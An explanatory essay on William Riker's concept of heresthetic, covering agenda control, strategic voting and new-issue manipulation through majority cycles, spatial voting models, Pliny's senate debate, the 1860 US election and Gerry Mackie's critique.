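# Heresthetics, framing and the strategic introduction of new issues in collective choice

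## What did William Riker mean by heresthetic?

Heresthetic is a political science term for structuring a choice, through its options, issues or procedure, so that one's own side wins without changing anyone's preferences. The American political scientist William H. Riker (1920–1993) coined the word in the early 1980s from the Greek *hairesis*, "choosing". A committee chair practises heresthetic by taking proposals in an order that favours their own side. So does a politician who faces defeat on one question and raises another that splits the majority.

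Neither of them has to change anyone's mind. This can work because, when there are more than two options, what the majority wants may depend on how the group poses the question.

### Majorities, cycles and the voter in the middle

When a group chooses between two options, majority rule selects the one more people prefer. With three or more options, the group can take a majority vote on each pair. An option that beats every other option in these votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

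A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose that three councillors must choose between a park, a library and a car park for an empty plot. Anna ranks them park, library, car park. Ben ranks them library, car park, park. Carla ranks them car park, park, library. The park beats the library by two votes to one (Anna and Carla), the library beats the car park (Anna and Ben), and the car park beats the park (Ben and Carla). Each councillor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, which political scientists call a majority cycle. Whatever the council picks, two of its three members would prefer another option.

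A chair who knows the three rankings can get whichever result he likes by choosing the order of voting, even though all three councillors vote honestly. The winner of the first vote goes on to face the remaining option, and that option always wins. If the first vote is between the park and the library, the park wins and then loses to the car park. If it is between the library and the car park, the library wins and then loses to the park.

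Cycles also occur in practice. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, recounts Warren Smith's analysis of the 2009 Romanian presidential election, in which Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană in the run-off by 50.33 to 49.66 per cent. Campaign polls that matched the leading candidates in pairs pointed to majorities for Crin Antonescu over Băsescu, Băsescu over Geoană, and Geoană over Antonescu, who was eliminated in the first round. The evidence has to come from polls because the ballots did not ask voters to rank all the candidates.

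Cycles cannot arise when everyone judges the options along the same issue dimension and likes an option less the further it lies from their ideal point. An issue dimension is a scale on which policies can be placed, such as more or less public spending, and a voter's ideal point is the policy on that scale that the voter likes best. Suppose that five committee members with such preferences want to spend 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 million on roads. The member at 40 is the median voter. The members at 10, 20 and 40 all prefer 40 to any higher figure, and the members at 40, 70 and 90 all prefer it to any lower one. So 40 beats every other budget and is the Condorcet winner. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948, and it is why so much commentary on elections is about the centre. When a second dimension is added, there is usually no option that beats all the others, which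 is what gives a new issue its power.

### Riker's definition and his three kinds

Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, starts from a committee of eleven that decides by majority. More than a thousand different coalitions could carry a vote in such a committee, and each might settle on something different. To explain what the committee does, Riker wants first the constraints that institutions, culture and earlier events impose, and then an account of where people pursuing their own goals would end up within those constraints. That still leaves what particular participants do to improve their chances: they invent options, revise them and get rid of them. Political scientists had neglected this part, he thought, and he named it heresthetics, "the method and art of influencing social decisions". (He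 wrote the word both with and without the final *s*.)

His running example was the Constitutional Convention of 1787. The delegates voted three times to have the national legislature elect the president, and put that method into the next-to-last draft. Its opponents kept inventing alternatives until one of them, a system of electors, won.

When Riker used the word in that address, he referred to a 1983 essay, but the idea already runs through his book *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). Its less technical sequel, *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), works through historical cases. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that by 1986 Riker distinguished three forms of heresthetic: agenda control, strategic voting and manipulation of dimensions.

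Control of the agenda, which the chair used in the case of the empty plot, covers the order of votes, the method of counting and which options come to a vote. In Kurrild-Klitgaard's example, the leaders of the House of Representatives refused to allow a vote during the impeachment of President Clinton on an alternative that they knew would pass. People in privileged positions usually hold this power, and to use it they need good information about what everybody else wants.

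Any voter can vote strategically, which means voting against one's true preference at one stage to get a better final result. For example, the supporter of a hopeless candidate might vote for a tolerable one to keep out a third. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable voting method is immune to this. If three or more outcomes are possible and no single person dictates the result, some voter in some situation will do better by voting insincerely. Strategic voting fits the general definition of heresthetic a little awkwardly, because the voter only fills in the ballot differently, without restructuring anything. Riker included it because it also changes the result without changing anyone's real preferences.

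Manipulation of dimensions means introducing a new issue, or a new option that makes a dormant issue matter, so that people who agreed on the old question are divided on the new one. Riker thought this was the most common form of heresthetic and devoted much of his later research to it. His best-known and perhaps most disputed example is the claim that Abraham Lincoln broke the Democratic Party's dominance by putting slavery on the political agenda. This form is also the hardest to document, because a historian has to establish both what the voters preferred and what the politician privately intended, and a skilled politician will disguise that intention.

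Other readers of Riker describe much the same strategies but divide them into more types. The Hungarian political scientist Körösényi, in *Stuck in Escher's staircase* (2010), counts five, because he separates adding an option on an existing issue from adding a new issue, and both of these from changing the standard by which people judge existing options.

People who expect to lose on the present question have the most reason to try heresthetic, since the winners have no cause to change the question. Shepsle (2003), in *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)*, finds in Riker's writings the idea that politicians trying to regain power give political life a rhythm that observers miss while watching those in office. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had made a closely related point in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He argued that every society contains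 far more potential conflicts than it can fight over at once, so whoever defines what the conflict is about gains power, and the losing side has a motive to replace it with another. Riker used the theory of voting to explain why replacing the conflict can change who wins.

It is less clear whether Riker's cases add up to a theory. Epstein and Shvetsova (2002), in *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court*, note that scholars had begun to ask whether others could build on his work or whether it was the idiosyncratic product of one gifted man. Because Riker picked manoeuvres that had succeeded, his cases cannot show how often such manoeuvres fail.

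### Where heresthetic shades into rhetoric

Riker contrasted his new word, heresthetic, with rhetoric. A speaker using rhetoric wins by persuading listeners to want or believe something else. With heresthetic, Riker (1991) wrote, "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all". Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who apply the idea to mergers of local governments, describe the heresthetician as finding and using a latent attitude that the audience already has.

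The line is clear in the case of the chair with the empty plot. It is harder to draw when the manoeuvre consists of raising an issue, because somebody has to raise it, usually in a speech. One of Riker's favourite cases, which Körösényi retells, concerns Warren Magnuson, a senator from the state of Washington. The federal government wanted to ship nerve gas from Okinawa across his state, and the Senate seemed certain to approve. The obvious argument against the shipment was the danger to local people, but that was unlikely to move senators from other states. Magnuson argued instead that the president had made an agreement with Japan without first getting the Senate's consent, as the constitution required. Senators who had no interest in Washington's safety cared a good deal about the Senate's powers, and they passed his amendment.

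Whether Magnuson's move counts as heresthetic or persuasion depends on what each senator already believed. Some may already have cared about the Senate's powers and thought that the president had overstepped. Magnuson only had to change the question they were voting on, which is heresthetic. Others may have come to that view because Magnuson argued it well, which is ordinary persuasion. The two groups can't be told apart from the roll call because they voted the same way.

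Körösényi goes further and concludes that heresthetic ultimately always works on preferences. He argues that raising an issue changes how much it counts in people's judgement, and that preferences have no political meaning apart from the context in which people apply them. Defenders of the narrower reading, including the political theorist Gerry Mackie, reply that Riker's techniques change the context of a decision, not the preferences themselves. Körösényi has the stronger argument about new issues, but his conclusion doesn't hold for all heresthetic, since the three councillors rank park, library and car park the same way whatever order the chair chooses.

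### Pliny and the freedmen

Riker's clearest and oldest case dates from AD 105, when the Roman consul Afranius Dexter died violently. Nobody knew whether members of his household had killed him or, if they had, whether he had ordered them to. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen, the former slaves in his household. Pliny the Younger, a senator and lawyer, proposed releasing them after interrogation. Other senators proposed banishing them to an island, and a third group proposed executing them. Pliny described the debate in a letter to the jurist Titius Aristo, which Roman Letters prints in English.

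Senators voted by moving to one side of the house or the other. The supporters of banishment and of death were sitting together, ready to defeat acquittal and settle their own differences afterwards. Pliny demanded that the presiding consul count the three groups separately. He argued that no court could carry out a sentence of both death and banishment, so people who wanted one should not stand with people who wanted the other. If three judges each favoured a different sentence, he said, nobody would add two of them together against the third. He also pointed out that, under the formula for a division, senators were to join those who agreed with them. He objected to voting in rounds because the proposals would not have equal chances, just as a gladiator who draws a bye waits, fresh, to fight the winner of an earlier bout. He admitted that a separate count might let acquittal win, but said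 that this was no objection.

Pliny gives no figures, so these are invented for illustration. Suppose that 40 of 100 senators favour acquittal, 35 banishment and 25 death, and that banishment is the second choice of both the acquittal and death groups. Banishment is then the Condorcet winner, beating acquittal by 60 to 40 and death by 75 to 25. Voting in rounds, as Pliny's opponents wished, leads to banishment, because the house first rejects acquittal by 60 to 40 and then chooses banishment over death. A single three-way count, as Pliny wished, gives acquittal the most votes. Pliny could therefore win by changing the method of counting, without persuading any senator to favour leniency.

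Pliny got his way on the procedure, but the senator who had proposed the death penalty then withdrew his motion and joined the supporters of banishment, and his followers went with him. Pliny supposed that the man feared acquittal would win a three-way count. In the invented numbers, the move turns a 40, 35 and 25 split into 60 for banishment against 40 for acquittal. The senator voted strategically, giving up his first choice to prevent his last. Riker cites Pliny's demand as an example of agenda control and the senator's response as an example of strategic voting.

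Pliny doesn't say which of the two remaining proposals won. Whitton, in *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, has him securing acquittal, while Hansley (2025), in *The Suspicious Death of Consul Afranius Dexter and the Chaotic Trial*, a popular retelling, has exile prevail. In the English text, Pliny remarks that acquittal had far more supporters than the other two proposals combined. That can hardly be right, because acquittal would then have won under any procedure, and neither Pliny's demand nor the retreat of the execution party's leader would have had any point. The story makes sense if acquittal had more support than either rival alone. In that case, banishment won if the whole execution party followed its leader across the floor. This is the likelier reading of the letter, but there is room for doubt because Pliny doesn't state the result, and he is the only witness and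 an advocate describing his own performance.

The invented numbers contain no cycle. One option beats each of the others head to head, and everyone could order the three from mild to severe, yet the method of counting still matters. Kurrild-Klitgaard points out that outcomes can depend on procedure even when a Condorcet winner exists, so heresthetic can matter even if cycles are rare.

### From a science of politics to an art

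McLean (2002), in *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)*, treats heresthetic as the product of a long intellectual journey and begins with a sentence Riker published in 1961. Riker wrote that most writers had treated legislative strategy as a mystical art, but that the theory of social choice might reveal "a science with quite coherent rules". According to the National Academies' *William Harrison Riker*, he had taken up game theory and the mathematics of voting in the mid-1950s and hoped to build a science of politics on them.

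Riker modeled his science of politics on economics. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for a Science of Politics*, quotes him in 1977 describing the theory of prices as about as good a science as physics, because it predicts an equilibrium, a resting point to which a market returns. Riker then absorbed the work of Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield, who had shown in the 1970s that majority rule almost always cycles when a group judges policies on several dimensions at once. In 1980 he concluded that politics had no fundamental equilibria to predict and that it deserved the name "the dismal science" more than economics did. Peter Ordeshook, with whom he had written a textbook, objected in the same journal issue that Riker was making too much of equilibrium as stability. Riker kept the assumption that people act rationally but gave up the hope of long-run prediction. He looked to institutions,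 and to the skill of the people who worked them, to explain results that voters' preferences did not fix. Damiani places the coining of "heresthetics" at this point in Riker's thinking, together with his argument for a more modest view of what democracy can deliver.

McLean pairs the 1961 quotation with one from *Agenda Formation*, published in 1993, the year Riker died. There Riker describes the things people talk about as possible subjects for group decision as a "misty swamp", from which politicians form the set of issues that a group actually considers. They do this by constitutional restriction and by "rhetorical and heresthetical maneuvers".

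## How can a new issue break up a winning majority?

A policy that beats every rival when a group is deciding one issue can lose once the group must also decide a second. Political scientists show this with the spatial model, which represents each issue as an axis and each policy and voter's ideal point as a position. In the simplest version, voters prefer the policy closer to their ideal point.

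### A worked example with three voters

Three council members have to set the annual budget for roads. A wants to spend nothing, B wants to spend 5 million and C wants to spend 10 million. B is the median voter, so 5 million beats every other amount in a majority vote. A and C both dislike the result, but they can't combine against it because they want to move it in opposite directions.

Now suppose somebody raises the issue of flood defences, on which the council currently spends nothing. B is content with that, but A and C would each like to spend 6 million. A policy is now a pair of numbers, spending on roads followed by spending on flood defences, both in millions. A's ideal point is (0,6), B's is (5,0) and C's is (10,6). The existing policy is (5,0), the same as B's ideal point.

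Distances on the map come from Pythagoras's theorem. A and the existing policy are 5 apart on roads and 6 apart on flood defences, so the distance between them is the square root of 25 + 36, or about 7.81. This calculation gives the two issues the same salience weight, meaning a million on one counts as much as a million on the other.

| Member | Ideal point | Distance to (5,0) | Distance to (5,4) | Distance to (2,2) |
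|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,6) | 7.81 | 5.39 | 4.47 |
| B | (5,0) | 0 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| C | (10,6) | 7.81 | 5.39 | 8.94 |

A proposes (5,4), which keeps the road budget unchanged and puts 4 million into flood defences. A and C are both closer to this than to (5,0), so it passes by two votes to one. B then offers A (2,2), which spends less on both roads and flood defences. A and B are both closer to (2,2) than to (5,4), so they pass it against C's vote. But C, who wants high road spending, is now worse off than at the start. When B proposes returning to (5,0), C agrees, and together they restore the original budget.

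Nobody's ideal point on roads has moved. A still wants to spend nothing on them and C still wants to spend 10 million. But the policy that nothing could beat before can now be beaten, and A and C, who disagree about roads, have become allies on flood defences.

General theorems show that these numbers are not unusual. Charles Plott proved in 1967 that, with two issues and an odd number of voters, an unbeatable policy normally requires one voter in the exact centre and all the others paired off on opposite sides of that voter. When no policy is unbeatable, the cycles that McKelvey found run through every point on the map. Someone who sets the order of votes and knows everybody's preferences could then, in principle, lead honest voters from any policy to any other.

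Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, thinks the usual gloss on this, "anything can happen", is overdrawn. He measures how far majority rule can stray using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. The council's yolk is centred near (5, 3.7) with a radius of about 2.3. A single vote can move policy farther from the centre by at most twice the radius, or about 4.7. Reaching an outlandish policy would take a long series of votes that jump back and forth across the map, and the smaller the yolk, the longer the series. A new issue therefore makes the old winner beatable without making every other policy a realistic prospect.

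### What kind of issue will do it?

Riker (1990), in *Heresthetic and Rhetoric in the Spatial Model*, asked which parts of a spatial model move. Nothing moves in the theorems of Black and Plott, which only identify the policy on which a group would settle. In Anthony Downs's account of elections, each party moves towards the median voter. In McKelvey's theorem, the person who controls the agenda moves the proposals. The voters' positions are fixed in all of these models.

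In spatial terms, rhetoric shifts voters' ideal points, as when a speaker persuades C that roads are a waste of money. Raising the issue of flood defences instead adds an axis to the map without moving the ideal points. The new axis helps the proposer only if the voters already have positions along it. A and C wanted flood defences before anybody mentioned them. If they had never thought about floods, the proposer would have had to persuade them first.

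The Constitutional Convention of 1787 shows where such ready-made views can come from. Under the Virginia plan, the national legislature would choose the president. Its drafters, like most other delegates, distrusted the state governments, and by that standard the method did well because it gave the states no part in the choice. According to Riker, its leading opponents, James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, were just as keen on a strong national government, but they judged the method by a second standard, whether the president would be independent of the legislature. Pennsylvania had a single-chamber legislature with very few checks on it, and the state's parties were already fighting about legislative supremacy, so its delegates brought this concern with them. James Madison did not arrive with the same concern but came to share Wilson's view during the summer, so persuasion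 played a part even in Riker's own running example.

Views on the new issue also have to cut across the old division. Suppose that A had wanted nothing for flood defences, B 3 million and C 6 million. The ideal points would then be (0,0), (5,3) and (10,6), which lie on a straight line with B in the middle. B's ideal policy would still beat every other, as it did when roads were the only issue. The council would start spending on flood defences, but no new alliance would form. An issue on which everyone agrees would not break up the majority either. If all three wanted to spend 6 million on flood defences, they would do so and go on disagreeing about roads.

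Hinich and Munger (1997) argue in *New Issues and the Dynamics of Political Choice* that a new issue in an election changes the candidates' positions if the existing ideological split already accounts for it, but changes the policy space itself if it falls outside that split. The effect therefore depends largely on whether voters see the new issue as part of the existing split. Riker's claim about Lincoln and slavery, for instance, holds only if slavery divided people who agreed on the older issues.

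### When nobody else wants the new issue

Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026), in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, study a much less favorable setting, in which only the people raising the issue want anything done about it. The existing voters all have positions on a left-right line. A small group, such as scientists with an urgent warning, joins them, and the enlarged electorate votes on whether to keep the group in. This could be a literal vote on the franchise, but Lageschulte and Nishimura mostly have public debate in mind, where people with acceptable views help decide which other views are acceptable.

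In Lageschulte and Nishimura's model, scientists who stay neutral between left and right are voted out unless they have a veto. The group decision is the centre of the yolk. Suppose, with invented figures, that this is (0,0) without the scientists and (0,1) with them, so that their presence moves it straight up the new axis. A voter at 5 on the right was 5 away from the old decision and is about 5.10 away from the new one, as is a voter at 5 on the left. Every voter on the left-right line is farther from the new decision, so they all vote to exclude the scientists.

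Suppose instead that the scientists lean to the right and the decision moves to (1,1). The right-wing voter is now about 4.12 from the decision, closer than before, and so has a reason to keep the scientists. The left-wing voter, now 6.08 away, has a stronger reason than before to expel them. The scientists stay if enough voters on one side gain for a majority to protect them. Oddly, if they want as much action as possible on their own issue, they should join the side whose pivotal voter, the one whose support decides the matter, is further from the centre. Their arrival can also lead a majority to expel voters at one end of the old spectrum.

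This seems to contradict the council example, where the new issue was useful because it cut across the old division. The two cases differ in who wants the new policy. Flood defences had support at both ends of the argument about roads, so their advocates did not need to take sides. The scientists have no support anywhere on the line, and can offer only their position on the old issue in exchange for protection. Doing so probably makes their cause partisan.

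The result also depends on how the model represents people without a view. Lageschulte and Nishimura describe a society with no prior commitments on the new issue, but they give every voter on the line an ideal point of zero, so any action counts as a loss. Someone with no view would be as happy with (0,1) as with (0,0) and would have no reason to expel anybody. The model better fits an issue on which most people would rather do nothing than one most people have never considered. It also assumes that ideal points are fixed and that voters look only one vote ahead. Lageschulte and Nishimura accept that real scientists and activists may do better by staying neutral, since they can sometimes change people's minds.

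### The losers' motive and the winners' replies

Riker thought that losing in politics differs from losing in a market. As Nurmi (1983) explains in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, a disappointed buyer goes without some private benefit, but the losers of a vote must live under a policy they dislike. They therefore keep looking for a way to reopen the question. If some other policy on the existing issues could beat the present one, they only need to find it and propose it. If the present policy beats every alternative, as 5 million did on roads, they need a new standard for judging it.

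That holds for one-against-one votes, but under other methods a new option may be enough, even if it has no chance of winning. In one of Nurmi's examples, the option with the most first choices wins. Four voters support one option and three support a rival. The three then introduce another option that attracts two of the four, and the rival wins with three votes.

Nurmi objects that the theory fits any course of events. It can attribute a government's fall to its opponents finding a new issue, and its survival to their not having found one yet. He adds that the theorems prove only that manipulation is possible, not that it happens often. He is right about the theory in that loose form. The first objection would not apply to a version that specified in advance which issues could divide the majority and who was in a position to raise them, because that version could turn out to be wrong.

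Finally, the losers must be able to raise the issue, so the winners' most obvious reply is to keep it off the agenda. Many legislatures have a germaneness rule, which requires amendments to stick to the subject of the bill. A presiding officer may decline to call on a member who wants to propose the issue. Members of the majority may also agree to support only what most of them endorse, a tactic that appears in the teaching notes *note 13 spatial theory*.

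These protections are incomplete. A germaneness rule protects B's 5 million for roads against any amendment that combines roads with flood defences, but it doesn't stop A and C from bringing a separate motion to set the flood defence budget at 6 million. The council then ends up at (5,6), which B likes less than any of the earlier policies. No proposal that changes only one budget can beat (5,6). A and B would both prefer (4,5) and could pass it together, but the rule forbids changing both budgets in one proposal. Miller attributes this kind of stability to institutions, because pure majority rule would not produce it.

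If B can't keep flood defences off the agenda, B may still be able to influence how the council divides the decision into questions. Miller points out that the result of voting issue by issue changes when the group defines the issues differently. Suppose the council votes first on total spending for the two budgets, then on how much more to spend on roads than on flood defences. The members' preferred totals are 6, 5 and 16 million, so the median is 6. Their preferred differences are −6, 5 and 4 million, so the median is 4. With a total of 6 million and 4 million more for roads than for flood defences, the same three members, voting honestly, give roads 5 million and flood defences 1 million instead of 6.

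B can also reply with a proposal that divides the new majority in turn. Under the amendment procedure that many parliaments use, the status quo enters only in the last vote, which, as Nurmi observes, gives it an advantage. Suppose A proposes (5,4) and B moves to amend it to (2,2). The amendment passes because A and B both prefer it. In the final vote it faces the existing policy, (5,0), and loses because B and C vote against it. B has kept the old policy by getting A to support an amendment that would lose the last vote.

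A can prevent this by voting strategically against the amendment. Then (5,4) goes into the final vote and beats (5,0) with the support of A and C. The alliance on flood defences lasts only if A rejects the amendment it prefers, and A has to know C's preferences well enough to see why it should.

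## Do manipulated outcomes make majority decisions meaningless?

The council's budget for roads and flood defences depended on which proposals came to a vote and who voted strategically. In *Liberalism Against Populism*, Riker concluded from such results that we cannot use a vote to learn what the people want, because they may have no collective preference, and if they do, the vote may not reveal it.

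### Riker's case against populism

Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, explains that Riker used "populism" to mean the belief that whatever the people as a body want should be policy, and that they are free when their wishes are law. He did not mean a style of politics that sets ordinary people against elites. Riker's liberalism gives elections a much more limited role. In his words, quoted by Kurrild-Klitgaard, "The function of voting is to control officials, and no more."

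The argument against populism starts from the fact that reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and we have no standard apart from the rules for deciding which winner is correct. Majority cycles may also exist unnoticed, because ballots seldom record full rankings. Because voters vote strategically and leaders control agendas, an observer cannot infer what people wanted from the votes alone. Riker concluded that every result depends partly on the voting method and on manipulation, and that we usually can't tell how much. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains that when Riker called such results arbitrary, he meant that they need not reflect voters' sincere preferences, not that they were random or unpredictable.

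Riker's argument is narrower than it first appears. He began with Rousseau's idea that citizens vote on what the common good requires, a question that may have a right answer. A large group can be good at finding such answers if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. Dowding points out that Riker then moved on to votes that express preferences and never really attacked Rousseau's idea.

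The longest reply to Riker is Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003). In its opening chapter, *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, Mackie recalls asking an acquaintance who knew China well about the student movement for democracy there. The man answered that Arrow and Riker had shown that democracy was meaningless, and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. Mackie protested that the models were wrong but couldn't say how.

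### Different rules, different winners

The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everybody prefers X to Y, the group must too. No single person may dictate the result. The group's choice between X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

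One of Mackie's examples shows why that last condition matters. Of 100 voters, 51 rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 14 rank them B, C, A. A majority ranks A first, so A beats both rivals head to head. The Borda count gives each voter's first choice two points and second choice one. B then wins with 114 points to A's 102 and C's 84, because no voter ranks B last and 49 rank A last. This result breaks Arrow's condition, since A would beat B by 51 to 49 if C dropped out. Mackie sees no good reason to insist on the condition, and it is less compelling than the others. But if we give it up, we are left with two respectable rules that produce different winners.

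The winner of a real election can also depend on the voting rule. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) re-examines the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The city used instant run-off voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Bob Kiss won. Kurt Wright would have won if the city had counted only first choices, and Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head.

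Mackie, in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, argues that such cases are unusual because real people's rankings resemble one another, so reasonable rules tend to agree. Simulations by Nicholas Miller, reported by Kurrild-Klitgaard and based on English elections from 1992 to 2010, give him some support. Two methods that use voters' full rankings picked the Condorcet winner almost every time, while plurality rule, which counts only first choices, missed it in about a quarter of cases. Much of the disagreement between rules therefore comes from one rule that ignores most of voters' rankings, which counts against that rule much more than against voting in general.

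### Two cycles before the Civil War

Mackie also reexamined Riker's historical cases. Apart from the Powell and Depew amendments, which belong with killer amendments, the most important are the Wilmot Proviso of 1846 and the presidential election of 1860. Riker saw these two as the first and last attempts to split the Democratic Party over slavery.

In 1846 President James Polk asked Congress for money to begin, in effect, acquiring the northern half of Mexico. Northern Democrats in the House of Representatives moved an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery in any land acquired. The House could grant the money alone, grant it with the proviso, or grant nothing. Riker claimed a cycle: majorities preferred the money with the proviso to the money alone, the money alone to nothing, and nothing to the money with the proviso. Mackie (2003), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, answers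 that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record and that the correct reading shows no cycle. If he is right about that vote, the claim fails, because a cycle of three options needs all three majorities. Riker also saw a sign of instability in Congress's initial decision to grant nothing, which he took to be the least popular option. Mackie attributes that decision to mischief and blunders.

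In 1860 Abraham Lincoln, the Republican, won a majority of the electoral college with about 40 per cent of the popular vote. He ran against Stephen Douglas, a northern Democrat, John Breckinridge, a southern Democrat, and John Bell, who stood for compromise. Voters recorded only a first choice, so Riker had to estimate how each candidate's supporters would have ranked the other three. As Mackie recounts, these estimates contain a cycle in which Douglas beats Lincoln, Lincoln beats Bell and Bell beats Douglas. Breckinridge loses to all three.

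Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, recalculated the result of the 1860 election under many voting rules, using both Riker's estimates and the average of a group of historians' estimates. They concluded that Douglas was plausibly the candidate who best represented the voters, although Bell might have won under some rules. Ratliff (2016), in *1860 Presidential Election*, prints a set of rankings that Tabarrok and Spector reconstructed. The figures in the table are percentages of all voters.

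| First choice | Share | Second choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 39.8 | Douglas 21.2, Bell 18.6 |
| Douglas | 29.4 | Bell 16.1, Lincoln 8.2, Breckinridge 5.1 |
| Breckinridge | 18.2 | Bell 11.2, Douglas 7.0 |
| Bell | 12.6 | Douglas 8.3, Breckinridge 2.6, Lincoln 1.7 |

With these rankings, Douglas beats both Lincoln and Bell by about 58 to 42, so he is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. To restore Riker's cycle, about 8 of the 21 percentage points of voters who ranked Lincoln first and Douglas second would have to put Bell second instead, and about 2 points of Douglas supporters would have to move Lincoln above Bell. The cycle therefore depends mainly on the second choices of Lincoln's voters, which nobody asked about at the time.

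Mackie, in *Antebellum politics concluded*, finds that Douglas wins under five different rules, including one-against-one votes, the Borda count and a run-off. Four of the five give the same full order: Douglas, Lincoln, Bell, Breckinridge. In the rankings above, Bell narrowly beats Lincoln, so even reconstructions that agree on Douglas disagree about who came next. Mackie argues that the election shows only that plurality rule and the electoral college worked badly with four serious candidates, and that supporters of democracy don't have to defend an electoral college designed to frustrate majorities. This is a fair answer to the charge that democracy as such is arbitrary, but Riker can still point to an election in which the voting method, perhaps more than the voters' preferences, decided who became president.

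Reviewers were divided over Mackie's work. McLean's *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009) describes Mackie as a declared enemy of Riker and quotes another reviewer, Don Herzog, who found one of Mackie's rebuttals "so devastating, so mortifying, that I stopped breathing when I read it". Hinich (2005), reviewing *Democracy Defended*, was impressed by the range of work Mackie covered but called his interpretation of it "excessively argumentative". In *Public Choice Defended*, Levmore granted for the sake of argument that all of Mackie's historical corrections were right and that Congress had never had a cycle, but he still thought the theory would survive. Similarly, if a doctor argues that obesity causes heart attacks and the doctor's own patients turn out to have suffered something else, the theory loses those examples but is not refuted.

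### How often do cycles occur?

Early mathematical estimates of the chance of a cycle assumed that every possible ranking was equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance approaches certainty as the number of options grows, and by 1982 Riker believed that cycles were almost universal but hard to see. Later calculations that allowed for groups of voters who think alike produced much lower estimates.

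Todd and Volić have made the most recent large count, using elections in which voters ranked the candidates. They found that 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian elections lacked a Condorcet winner. That is 16 of 1,936, or 0.8 per cent. In one of the American cases, the 2021 election for Minneapolis's second ward, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won the seat after an instant run-off.

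The figures are higher for small groups. Of the 22,309 online polls that Todd and Volić examined, mostly small ones with many options, 26 per cent had no Condorcet winner. Some of these were probably ties, which are common when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counts ties separately in a varied collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. One option beat all the others in 86 per cent of cases, and in another 8 per cent an option tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent or so, every option lost to at least one other. Adrian Van Deemen, whose survey Kurrild-Klitgaard summarises, found cycles in 9 to 10 per cent of 265 collective choices. He noted that few researchers had looked at committees, boards and cabinets. Malthe Munkøe studied party negotiations over mayors in Denmark in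 2009 and found probable cycles in 4 of 97 cases.

These counts rule out Riker's belief that cycles are nearly everywhere, at least when a large electorate chooses among a few candidates. They are much less informative about policy. Ingham points out that a legislature dividing a budget among three purposes has an endless range of options, and no survey could ask its members to rank them all. If members generally like compromises between options, the theorems from the spatial model imply that there is almost never a Condorcet winner. Both this conclusion and the opposite belief rest on assumptions about preferences rather than on observation.

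A stable policy does not prove that there is no cycle. Mackie cites laboratory experiments in which committees settled on a decision instead of cycling. Ingham replies that the experimenters had deliberately given their subjects preferences with no Condorcet winner, so a majority still preferred another option to the one the committee chose.

Levmore thinks Congress is about the worst place to look for cycles. Its members vote yes or no on one motion at a time and normally can't bring back a proposal that has lost, so the vote that would complete a cycle doesn't take place. Parties and committees also narrow the options beforehand. He expects far more cycles in primaries with many candidates, or in a class choosing the format of its exam. This is plausible, but it has the same weakness that Nurmi found in Riker's theory of succession, because an observer can't tell whether a cycle is hidden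 or absent. An average over ordinary elections may also understate what matters to a theory of heresthetic, because likely losers have the most reason to look for a divisive issue when the stakes are high.

Some political theorists hope that discussion will prevent cycles by getting people to see an issue along a single dimension. An experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that deliberation did move preferences in that direction. But Ingham notes that the participants' preferences already had a Condorcet winner before they deliberated, so there was no cycle to prevent. Levmore adds that discussion can just as easily create a cycle, when someone in a group choosing between A and B comes up with a clever compromise.

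### Can strategic voting hide what people want?

Mackie accuses Riker of a simple fallacy, inferring that we can never tell whether a result was manipulated because we sometimes can't. Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way, and compares him to a man who fails to catch one of his wife's remarks and decides that he can never know what she has said. But Dowding doesn't think Riker's main claim depends on the mistake.

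The amount of strategic voting depends on the procedure. Bjørn Erik Rasch, whose work Kurrild-Klitgaard also summarises, found it to be rare in the Norwegian parliament between 1989 and 2011, where members vote on proposals one after another until one wins a majority. Insincere votes also don't always take a group further from what its majority wants. In the invented figures for Pliny's debate, the execution party's strategic vote secured banishment, the Condorcet winner. An observer would have misjudged how many senators wanted the freedmen executed, but would have correctly identified the sentence that could beat each of the others.

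### If votes are arbitrary, is removal arbitrary too?

Riker wanted to keep elections as a way to remove officials. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected in "Democracy and Social Choice" (1986) that his argument undermines this use of elections. If the result of a vote is arbitrary, so is an official's removal by vote, and officials who may lose their jobs whatever they do have no reason to behave well. Mackie makes the same objection.

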